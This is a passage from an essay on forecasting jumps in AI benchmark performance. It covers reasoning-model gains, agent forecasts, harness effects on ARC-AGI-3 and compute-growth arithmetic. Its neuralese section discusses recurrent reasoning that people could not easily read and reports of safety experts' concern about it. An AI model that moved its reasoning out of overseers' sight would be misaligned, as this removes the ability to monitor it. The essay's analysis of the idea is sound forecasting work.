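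Epoch AI measured the gain by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores and compute of OpenAI's GPT models. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute matching o1's score would take, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, this compute-equivalent gain was about 9. Across several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models and three benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 (no gain) to 100, with a central value near 10. At fivefold growth a year, a gain of 10 equals 17 months of compute growth and a gain of 100 equals 34 months.

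These estimates are rough, for several reasons:

- **Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplies that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. If the total is 10, each contributes a factor of about 3, and a chart of training compute has no place for the second.
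- **The GPT curve gives compute too much credit.** Each GPT model also had better pre-training methods than the one before. Compute therefore looks more powerful than it is, and the curve requires too little of it to match o1. This would make the true gain larger than 9.
- **Small score differences near the top of a benchmark imply large differences in compute.** On an S-shaped curve where tenfold compute takes a score from 50% to 73%, going from 50% to 52% takes 1.2 times the compute. Going from 95% to 97% takes 3.4 times.
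- **The pairs are partly guesswork.** The Anthropic estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.

Reinforcement learning works only if the base model sometimes succeeds. Two versions of GPT-4o from before o1's release scored about 49% on both GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, which would give the training plenty of successes to reinforce. But GPT-4o is a finished chat model, so its scores are only indirect evidence about its base model. They suggested that the method could work, but not when OpenAI would make it work, since earlier models could also solve plenty of easier problems.

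Forecasting the gain on a particular benchmark would have been even harder. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, but raised scores by more than 5 points on most. Results on two benchmarks fit the obvious rule that reasoning training helps where a program can check the answer. Reasoning models scored far above the earlier trend on Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics contest, while scores on a creative-writing benchmark hardly changed.

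Other cases don't fit this pattern. On AidanBench, which asks for many different answers to open-ended questions, o1 beat GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had a reputation for writing well and probably had more training compute. Reasoning barely helped on GeoBench, where a model guesses the location of a photograph, but it helped noticeably on VPCT, another image benchmark. Even in mathematics, the order varied by developer. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's did the opposite.

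A forecaster in 2024 could have predicted that reasoning training would help on most benchmarks and been right about 90% of the time. This prediction would have been fairly easy, because benchmark designers prefer questions with checkable answers. It would not have identified the exceptions or the size of each gain.

### Dated forecasts for AI agents

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) made its predictions in February 2025, after the release of o1 but before most of its successors. It first compared six ways of forecasting the best available score, using 38 existing models. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, then used that to predict the benchmark score. The general measure was either a combined benchmark score like that of Ruan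 and colleagues or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers. The table gives each method's typical error in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |

The two best forecasting methods start from a model's release date, which reflects better development methods as well as more compute. But a trend over time spreads past breakthroughs evenly across the years, so it can be right on average and still miss every jump. These errors were also measured in short tests, some covering only two months.

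The team chose release date and Chatbot Arena rating because both were available for nearly all leading models. They made separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best agents anyone had built. An agent here is a model plus software that lets it run commands and edit files.

| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
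| Cybench (computer security challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert baseline = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The forecast for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high. That is less than the method's typical error in the earlier tests. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and that model was still among the strongest at coding in January. Assuming no progress would have given an error of 19 points, because the best known agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% when the team made its forecast.

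Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, but this forecast was too high. One possible explanation is that their curve rises toward 100%, while faulty tests could keep actual scores below that. If a tenth of the tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, a model that would otherwise score 87% would score 78%. Another possible explanation is that some of the best agents in their data already used extra compute at inference, so the trend partly included its effect.

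The forecast for simple agents is harder to check because this requires running the team's own agent on newer models. The predicted 54% was below the 62.2% that the best agent had already reached with a 2024 model. The team's own agent scored only about 33% with the same model, so better software around the model had added about 29 points. Later scores also come from different setups. For example, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) takes its 2026 results from both developers' launch tables and an independent SWE-bench test. Comparable results for Cybench and RE-Bench are harder to find, partly because those scores also depend on the agent and how many attempts it gets.

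The forecasts of when a benchmark would reach a given score were much less precise. The team expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. It expected them to match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The RE-Bench interval spans almost eight years, so it would include most possible dates for a jump.

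### What the latest score predicts

The simplest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found that this works better than averaging all past results. They tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated questions and predicted each model's accuracy on the next year's or month's questions. Using only the latest result cut the average error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. On monthly data, every forecasting method that also modelled the trend did better still.

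These tests give the same model different questions, whereas a benchmark record comes from a new model answering the same questions. Thomas and colleagues therefore give a good reason to prefer recent test results when choosing a model, but they did not test whether today's record predicts the next one. The next record can't be lower than the current one, and a forecast that repeats the current record can never predict a jump.

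Recent gains may be no better as a guide. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post, compared how much each task improved from a small model to one with 7 billion parameters, and from there to DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion. The correlation between the two gains was zero. Noise alone would have made it negative, because a lucky score for the middle model inflates the first gain and shrinks the second. A zero correlation is roughly what one would expect if each task's score follows its own S-shaped curve and most of the rise happens within one step in model size. A task that has just risen may be near its ceiling, while one that has stayed flat may be about to rise. A 40-fold step between models leaves little chance of measuring a task partway through its rise. Ruan and colleagues got finer spacing by combining many model families, which is probably one reason they could predict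 what could not be predicted from the post's comparison.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

The best-known ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026 came from two harnesses, so they are not all directly comparable. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different developers.

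| Model | Date | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's report on that model. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% covers only the public games, so it is not directly comparable with Astra's 99.9%.

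Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. Switching Astra to the other harness added another 37 points.

The harness also changed the relation between spending and score. ARC Prize spent $26,000 on Astra's run with the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, according to TNW. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best standard result. The adapter used 49% fewer tokens on tasks that Astra solved with both harnesses. A forecaster who tracked only inference compute would have expected the more expensive run to score higher.

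Part of this was foreseeable, because OpenAI published its harness comparison on July 29, five weeks before Astra's launch. The comparison included a video of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. Sol solved all six levels with the other harness. After that date, forecasters had reason to make two forecasts of Astra's score, one for each harness.

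The jump was also somewhat predictable from the standard scores by late July. An S-shaped curve over time, drawn through 0.50% in late March and 30.2% on July 24, gives about 66% for September 3, close to the actual 62.7%. A straight line through the same two scores gives about 40%. Dating the first score by its model's release in February instead of the benchmark's launch lowers the S-curve forecast to 56%. The close match is partly luck, since the curve was chosen in hindsight and drawn through only two data points. Still, by the end of July, a score above 50% within two months was a reasonable guess.

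In April, every leading model scored 0.50% or less, so the scores could not show whether a rise would come in 2026 or in 2029. The score trend therefore gave about six weeks of warning, and only after most of the uncertainty about whether models could play the games had been resolved.

It is unclear how much of the rise came from a new method rather than greater use of existing ones. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and major investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. These cover nearly every stage of building a model, so the announcement does little to distinguish between the two explanations.

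### Why a combined index is smoother

In the model of Ho and colleagues, the score on a single benchmark can jump while overall capability grows steadily. They estimate that the best available capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, the score on a benchmark with a slope of 6, as in the earlier example, can rise from 16% to 84% in a year.

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer data. The index is smoother than individual benchmarks, partly because some benchmarks are always in the middle of their range when others are near 0% or 100%. It also averages benchmarks that jumped with others that did not.

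The arrival of reasoning models is visible on this scale, but it looks much less dramatic. GPT-4o scores 1.77, and o1 in its stronger setting scores 2.28. The difference of 0.51 equals about eleven months of average progress, though OpenAI released the two models only about seven months apart. At the slope for Meta's models, 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute, the same difference corresponds to about 20 times the compute. This is within the range that Epoch AI found on single benchmarks, although the slope for Meta's models may not apply to OpenAI's.

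The index is therefore better for forecasting general progress, but less useful for forecasting one benchmark. To convert the index into a benchmark score, a forecaster needs the benchmark's difficulty, which Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Nearly all models score close to zero on these, where the curve is flat, so scores on a hard benchmark and an extremely hard one look almost the same. A forecast that used the estimated difficulty would tend to predict the rise too late.

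The index also doesn't capture specialisation. It underpredicted Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overpredicted Gemini 2.0 Flash's, which suggests that Anthropic had concentrated more on coding. If a developer focuses on one kind of task, its models' scores on that task can jump while the index hardly changes.

A smooth trend is not strong evidence that an index measures the right thing. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a separate capability scale, which had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index across 504 models and 0.88 with release date across 757. The paper notes that almost any competent measure would pass these checks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the main factor behind benchmark scores also follows release date. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included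 no reduction. Benchmark scores may rise together partly because developers improve many separate skills at once. If so, a steady index gives little assurance that a particular skill will improve on schedule.

### The inputs that outsiders lack

Forecasting from compute requires models for which outsiders know both the compute and the benchmark score. Costa's audit found compute estimates for all 35 open systems but only 8 of the closed ones, and METR's measure of task length for 26 systems, all closed. Only seven systems had both. Costa fits a line to those seven but warns against reading it as a scaling law, because the systems come from a short period and much else changed along with compute.

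The gaps in the compute data are not random, because developers have become more secretive over time and closed models tend to set the records. The fits in this section that use compute therefore rely mostly on open models and older closed ones. Applying them to a new closed model means assuming that its developer turns compute into scores at a similar rate, and a new method breaks that assumption.

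Base-model scores are even scarcer. Outsiders can download an open base model and measure its pass@k on any benchmark. But for most closed frontier models, developers publish no base-model scores and sell access only to the final version, trained with reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the base model was close to a threshold before that training began.

Forecasters can see release dates, prices, scores on standard benchmarks and, increasingly, the effect of the harness. They can also study open base models as stand-ins for closed ones. This would help most if open models reached a threshold first, but with reasoning models a closed one came first. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, an open model, the following January.

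## Estimating when an unworkable technique will work

Someone who knows of a technique that fails today can try to work out when it will succeed. The calculation has four steps:

1. Name the technique and the benchmark it should raise.
2. Explain why it fails now.
3. Measure how far today's models fall short of the threshold.
4. Divide that distance by the rate at which the missing input grows.

The division uses logarithms, because compute grows by multiplication. If the technique needs G times today's input, and the input grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

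T = ln G / ln g.

A technique that needs 100 times today's compute would start to work in about 2.9 years if compute grows fivefold a year. Developers also learn to get the same results from less compute. If that efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the wait falls to about 1.7 years. The table gives the wait in years, and its last column uses more cautious growth rates.

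| Compute needed, as a multiple of today's | Compute 5× a year | Compute 5×, efficiency 3× | Compute 4×, efficiency 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Forecasters rarely know G precisely. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a G between 10 and 10,000 means a wait of 0.9 to 3.4 years. Growth this fast reduces a thousandfold uncertainty about the threshold to an uncertainty of only two and a half years about the date, though that is still a lot for anyone trying to predict next year's scores.

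Suppose a forecaster spreads their probability evenly over the logarithm of G within this range. If the technique works at all, it has a 45% chance of starting to work within two years. If they think there is a 60% chance that it ever works, the overall chance is 27%. Two years without success should lower that 60% to about 45%, whereas a forecaster who ignores the possibility that the technique never works will only keep moving the date back.

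Step 2 matters because the missing input may not be training compute. If reinforcement learning fails because the base model almost never succeeds, the relevant measure is the shortfall in successful groups. Suppose the success rate is 100 times too low and compute grows fivefold each year. If each fivefold increase multiplies the success rate by ten, the model needs 25 times the compute, which takes two years. If each increase only triples the success rate, it takes 4.2 years. If a new method fails because the established one is still better, the relevant measure is how much compute must grow before the new method overtakes it. A tiny error in a fitted exponent can shift the estimated date of that crossover by years.

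### How fast the inputs grow

Fivefold annual growth in compute is within the historical range, but Epoch AI put the current rate at about fourfold in 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold gap takes 3.3 years to close instead of 2.9, which is a small difference compared with the uncertainty about the gap itself.

Compute growth has also been fairly predictable. In 2022, Epoch AI extrapolated from data on more than a hundred notable models and projected that the largest training run of 2025 would take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. By 2025, the largest runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

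The longer-range projections depend on how long the fast growth lasts. Compute was doubling every six months, compared with about every 20 months before deep learning. At the older rate, a 100-fold gap would take 11 years to close. Spending on compute cannot outgrow the economy forever, so Epoch AI thought the fast trend could last another 8 to 18 years, and gave most weight to 8. The projection assumes a gradual slowdown, to about 3.6-fold growth a year from 2025 to 2030 and 2.4-fold a year in the 2030s.

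Epoch AI combined this projection with researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates of how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The projection reached her lowest estimate in 2030, the median in 2046 and the highest in 2072. For the median estimate, uncertainty about compute growth gave an interval from 2039 to 2060. The choice of estimate moved the date by 42 years, twice as much as uncertainty about growth did, so a better forecast of compute growth would not have helped much without a better estimate of the compute required.

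The assumption that efficiency grows threefold a year is less well supported than the one about compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a smaller total of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Without the switch to Transformers and the better division of compute, their figures leave a gain of about 2.6-fold over the eleven years, or 9% a year. At that rate, a 100-fold gap takes 2.7 years to close, almost as long as with no efficiency gains.

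The average efficiency rate therefore already includes past method changes. A forecaster who uses it to predict when one new method will work assumes that other new methods will keep arriving in the meantime. The gains from those methods also may not carry over to the one being forecast. For example, a better way to pre-train language models doesn't help a technique that uses most of its compute to simulate physics.

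For some techniques, growth in total compute is the wrong rate to use. If a technique gets 1% of a developer's compute, the developer can give it up to 100 times as much by moving compute from other work, without waiting for new data centres.

Something like this happened with reasoning models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, almost certainly counting only the reasoning training, and released it four months after o1. At that pace, a 100-fold gap in compute would close in eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on reasoning training instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions.

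This kind of growth ends when the technique has taken over most of the budget. If reasoning training starts at a thousandth of total compute and grows tenfold every four months, while the total grows fourfold a year, it catches up with the total after about 15 months. It can then grow only as fast as the total does. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to reach this point perhaps within a year, and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow afterward. A forecaster therefore needs one growth rate for the period when compute is being shifted to a new technique and another for the period after it.

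### What a trillion times more compute could do

Step 1 requires a list of candidate techniques. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made one in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Kokotajlo asked what developers could have built with the methods of 2020 if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the largest projects would have had about 10³⁵. He gave five answers:

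- **OmegaStar** enlarges AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, about ten million times, to the size of a human brain. It then trains on 30,000 other games as well.
- **Amp(GPT-7)** is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, trained on text, audio and video. Copies of it split tasks into parts, search the web, check facts and call one another.
- **Crystal Nights** evolves intelligent creatures in a simulated world.
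- **Skunkworks** designs machines by testing huge numbers of variants in detailed simulations.
- **Neuromorph** simulates brains based on imperfect scans and searches for versions that learn. One year of one brain costs about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Some of these are detailed enough for a rough calculation. Cotra estimated that repeating evolution would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a million times more than this imaginary budget. Kokotajlo thought that designers could plausibly reduce this a millionfold, for example by starting with large-brained animals and selecting directly for intelligence. Today's largest training runs use about 10²⁶ FLOP. With fivefold growth each year, they would reach 10³⁵ FLOP in 13 years, which would be enough if the savings are real, and 10⁴¹ in 21 years. The result depends almost entirely on the millionfold saving, which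 nobody has tested.

Kokotajlo put the chance that transformative AI would appear within five years in this scenario at 90%. He would have said 99% without allowing for unknown problems or other people's views. Cotra's estimates implied about 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who raised their estimate from 50% to 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050. The estimates depend mainly on whether a large but finite amount of compute can make up for missing ideas. He argues that five quite different projects would all have to fail, but this argument is weaker if they would fail for a common reason, such as a need for some mental structure that none of these searches can find.

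The exercise gives an upper bound on the compute a particular technique needs, not an estimate of when it will start working. Amp(GPT-7) shows how far that bound can be above the actual threshold. By 2025, developers were selling language-model agents that searched the web, ran code and delegated parts of a task to other copies, using models trained with roughly a hundred-millionth of the compute in the proposal. These agents were much weaker than the system Kokotajlo imagined, but the basic arrangement worked. A forecaster who treated 10³⁴ FLOP as the threshold would have expected to wait until about 2036.

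A smaller multiple would be more useful for forecasting benchmarks. If researchers listed what today's methods could do with 100 or 10,000 times more compute, each item would have a rough date within the next six years, and experiments on small models could rule some out.

### When neuralese would be worth its cost

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues (April 2025), applies similar reasoning to a single technique. A language model normally carries its reasoning forward by writing it out as text. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, roughly as much as one number inside the model. The model's internal vectors contain thousands of such numbers. If the model could pass a vector from its last layers back to its first, each step could send the next more than a thousand times as much information. The scenario calls this "neuralese", because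 people could not easily read it.

Step 2 of the procedure is to explain why developers had not adopted neuralese. *AI 2027* guesses that the gain was too small to justify the loss of training efficiency. In ordinary pre-training, the whole text is known in advance, so the model can learn to predict all the tokens in a sentence at the same time. With neuralese, the input at each position includes a vector from the previous position, so the model has to process the tokens one by one. In reinforcement learning, the model already writes its attempts one token at a time, so neuralese reduces efficiency less. But that stage was too small a part of training for neuralese to add much.

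The scenario forecasts that the trade-off will look "much better" by April 2027, because techniques will improve and a larger share of training will come after pre-training. It gives no figures, but an invented example can illustrate the calculation. Suppose neuralese multiplies pre-training compute by ten, leaves reinforcement learning compute unchanged, and provides a threefold compute-equivalent gain. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of training compute without neuralese, adding neuralese raises the total 9.9-fold, which outweighs the gain. Neuralese breaks even when that share is about 78%, or 50% if better techniques reduce the pre-training multiplier from ten to five.

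Outsiders could track the share of compute used for reinforcement learning, at least for open models. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute as pre-training for DeepSeek-R1, under 1% for one of Nvidia's models and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The forecast depends just as much on the size of the penalty and the gain, which outsiders would find much harder to learn.

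The forum post *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* quotes another version of the forecast, probably an earlier one. That version predicts that research will reduce the efficiency loss and increase the gain by April 2027, but does not mention the growing share of later training. The current version is better because it names something measurable. Neither version specifies what would count as success. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* defines neuralese more strictly, as reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence, and points to a prediction market on the question. It notes that no such model had worked at scale, despite significant effort.

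Early in September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which some layers of the model run more than once before it writes each token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it, according to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also promised more details of the architecture, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

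This technique is much more limited than the one in *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, gives the example of a model with four layers that runs the middle two three times. Each token gets eight layers of processing, as in an ordinary eight-layer model, and the model still has to write the token down before continuing. In the scenario, the vectors would replace the written steps. When layers loop within one token, the model can also still process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, so OpenAI did not have to solve the problem that *AI 2027* gave as the reason for delay.

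Astral Codex Ten explains that models learn to reason in words partly by reading people who do so, but they cannot yet be trained to loop until they solve a whole problem. The scenario's forecast therefore remains open until April 2027. Astra is some evidence that developers are moving toward full neuralese, but it does not show that full neuralese has become worthwhile.

The looped design also shows how step 3 can go wrong when the forecaster measures the wrong cost. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained small language models that ran a block of layers one, two, four or eight times. They fitted the formula

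L = E + A(N₁ + r^φ N₂)^(−α) + B D^(−β),

where L is the loss, N₁ is the number of parameters used once, N₂ is the number in the repeated block, r is the number of repetitions and D is the amount of training text. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much repetition is worth. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks. If it were 0, repetition would add nothing. The researchers found a value of 0.46, so four repetitions are worth about 1.9 separate blocks.

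At four repetitions, a model with 410 million parameters did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. If the formula holds at larger scales, looping will never reach a given loss with less training compute than an ordinary model. A forecaster who measured the gap in training compute would have predicted that developers would never adopt looping.

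A developer might adopt looping anyway because the finished model takes less memory. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* gives this explanation, saying that 100 layers run twice might reason nearly as well as 200 layers and cost less to deploy. Kahn says instead that looping reduces the computation needed for each prompt. Kahn's explanation fits less well with the results of Schwethelm and colleagues, whose looped model needed more computation per token than the ordinary model it matched. A looped model could still use less computation in total if it wrote fewer tokens. Their experiments covered only a 50-fold range of compute and measured loss rather than reasoning, so looping may help more with reasoning than their formula suggests.

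### Whether reinforcement learning had to wait

The procedure can also be applied to past techniques, to estimate whether they arrived as soon as they could have. A common explanation for the timing of reasoning models is that reinforcement learning needed better base models. On this view, models before the GPT-4 generation could not produce useful long chains of reasoning, and reinforcement learning was too fragile to create this ability from nothing, although it could strengthen it where it already existed. The threshold experiments support the general idea, since training had no effect when the desired behaviour was too rare.

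DeepSeek-R1 gives a rough check on the date. Its benchmark scores were close to o1's, and its base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. The largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the spring of 2025. At fourfold growth a year, they would have passed 3 × 10²⁴ in late 2022, nearly two years before OpenAI announced o1. But DeepSeek had better training methods than anyone had in 2022. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, developers could not have trained an equally good base model until late 2023, less than a year before o1.

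Reinforcement learning itself would not have been too expensive. Epoch AI estimates that R1's took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly $1 million. Phi-4-reasoning's took less than 10²⁰ FLOP, but Microsoft had first trained the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, so that figure is weak evidence of what the first reasoning model needed.

A weaker base model than R1's might also have been good enough. Bansal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the grade-school mathematics performance of a base model trained with about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 was trained with more than 10,000 times as much compute in 2020. If compute were the only requirement, developers could have started using reinforcement learning on easy problems years before o1.

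That comparison probably makes an early start look too easy. Bansal and colleagues used a modern training recipe, and grade-school problems need only short solutions. The benchmarks o1 became known for need much longer solutions, which a base model gets entirely right far less often. The threshold at which reinforcement learning starts to work may therefore vary by benchmark, and models may have passed it for easy mathematics years before they passed it for hard mathematics, around 2023.

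Ordinary development work probably also caused some of the delay. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023. A forecaster who correctly predicted when base models would be good enough would still have been early by however long it took to make the method work. Applying today's reinforcement learning to base models from 2020 and 2022 would help separate the two causes of delay.

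### How people did on past jumps

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks that also asked about AI milestones. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Forecasters also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the result that models went on to achieve, and experts gave 21.4%. The two questions are closely related, so these misses are only slightly stronger evidence of a general bias than one miss would be.

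When a benchmark score exceeds a forecast, the forecasters may have underestimated how fast existing methods would improve, failed to foresee a new method, or both. They can estimate the size of each error by comparing the forecast with the best score reached without the new method by the same date. If the forecast was 40%, the best model without the new method scored 55% and the best model with it scored 80%, then 15 points of the error come from underestimating existing methods and 25 from not foreseeing the new one. This split is rough because developers usually stop putting their best efforts into the old method once the new one works.

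Forecasters seem to have made both errors on mathematics. Before o1 came out, GPT-4o solved about half of the hardest problems in MATH without reasoning training, so much of the progress on that benchmark came from the trend. The Olympiad results came from reasoning models, which did not exist in 2022. The procedure would have helped forecast those results only if someone had put reinforcement learning on language models on the list and judged that its threshold was near.

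The error in a more recent forecast is harder to separate into causes. A panel run by the same institute gave a median forecast of 14% for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The later result was 33%, or 5 of 15 problems, about three more than the median forecast. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the chance is higher when many models try and only the best result counts. The panel was probably too pessimistic, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much. Determining whether the panel misjudged the trend or missed a new method would also require the score of a comparable model trained the old way.

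Trend-based forecasts can also be too high, as Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified was. Raising every forecast by the size of the last miss would therefore be a mistake. Forecasters need a better list of techniques if they missed a new method, and better estimates of growth rates if they misjudged a trend.

### How AI models did

AI models can read far more research than any person, so they might be good at listing techniques and judging which will work. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. About a quarter of the results were in AI. They asked each model whether an advance would happen, which of four approaches would achieve it, how the model would go about it, and when it would happen.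 The main scores cover only results that appeared after a model's training data ended.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the right approach in 79.2% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 49.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 57% for always answering no. The other five models also did about as well as chance at predicting whether an advance would happen.

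The 79% figure overstates how well a model could do step 1, because the question supplies the right technique along with three wrong ones. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own approach, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what had worked. The models also chose the right approach less often in AI (53.4% on average) than in most other fields.

The near-chance accuracy in predicting whether advances would happen may be partly due to the test's design. GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on results from before its cutoff, many of which it had presumably read about. The false claims are altered versions of real findings. For example, one real finding was that certain compounds strengthen and prolong the effect of opioid painkillers in mice, and the altered claim was that they do not. A model that cannot tell a real finding from its near-opposite might still be able to judge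 whether a technique is close to working.

All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, and GPT-5.4's were late by a median of 6.5 months. The test's design explains some of this. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025 and the last results date from March 2026, so its guesses could be years late but at most about seven months early. The test also could not include advances that were taking longer than expected and had not happened yet.

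Questions about the future avoid this problem, provided that researchers eventually count all of them. In April 2026, the record on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether models can operate a computer, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of them had predicted. The models misjudged a trend, since a gain of 3.8 points does not require a new method. This is also only one question, and the questions that resolve first will tend to be those where progress was fast.

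Given the same background material on 100 AI results, people were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right approach in 67% of cases, compared with 40%. But the participants answered after many of the results had come out. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but they may still have half-remembered some of the others. GPT-4o is also much weaker than GPT-5.4 at choosing approaches, so the comparison does not show whether people still have an advantage over newer models.

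## What past breakthroughs can and cannot teach

Forecasts that a technique will start working once it gets enough compute rely partly on history. Deep neural networks needed graphics chips and reasoning models needed capable base models, so other techniques may also lack something similar. How much these few cases support a forecast depends on how common jumps are, whether anyone could have predicted them, and how many techniques got enough compute and still failed.

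### How often technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, searched the history of technology for discontinuities, in areas from bridge building to explosives. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend predicted, and measures its size in years. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers counted discontinuities of at least 10 years. They called those of at least 100 years large, and those that clearly departed from an established trend robust.

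A study of 38 trends found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only ten events caused a discontinuity that was both large and robust, but some of them affected several trends, so 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such discontinuity.

AI Impacts (2019) treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound because the researchers were deliberately looking for jumps, so this 32% is not a base rate. They collected about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, partly by asking on social media and offering a bounty, and followed no formal procedure for choosing cases. They had not finished examining about fifty of the suggestions.

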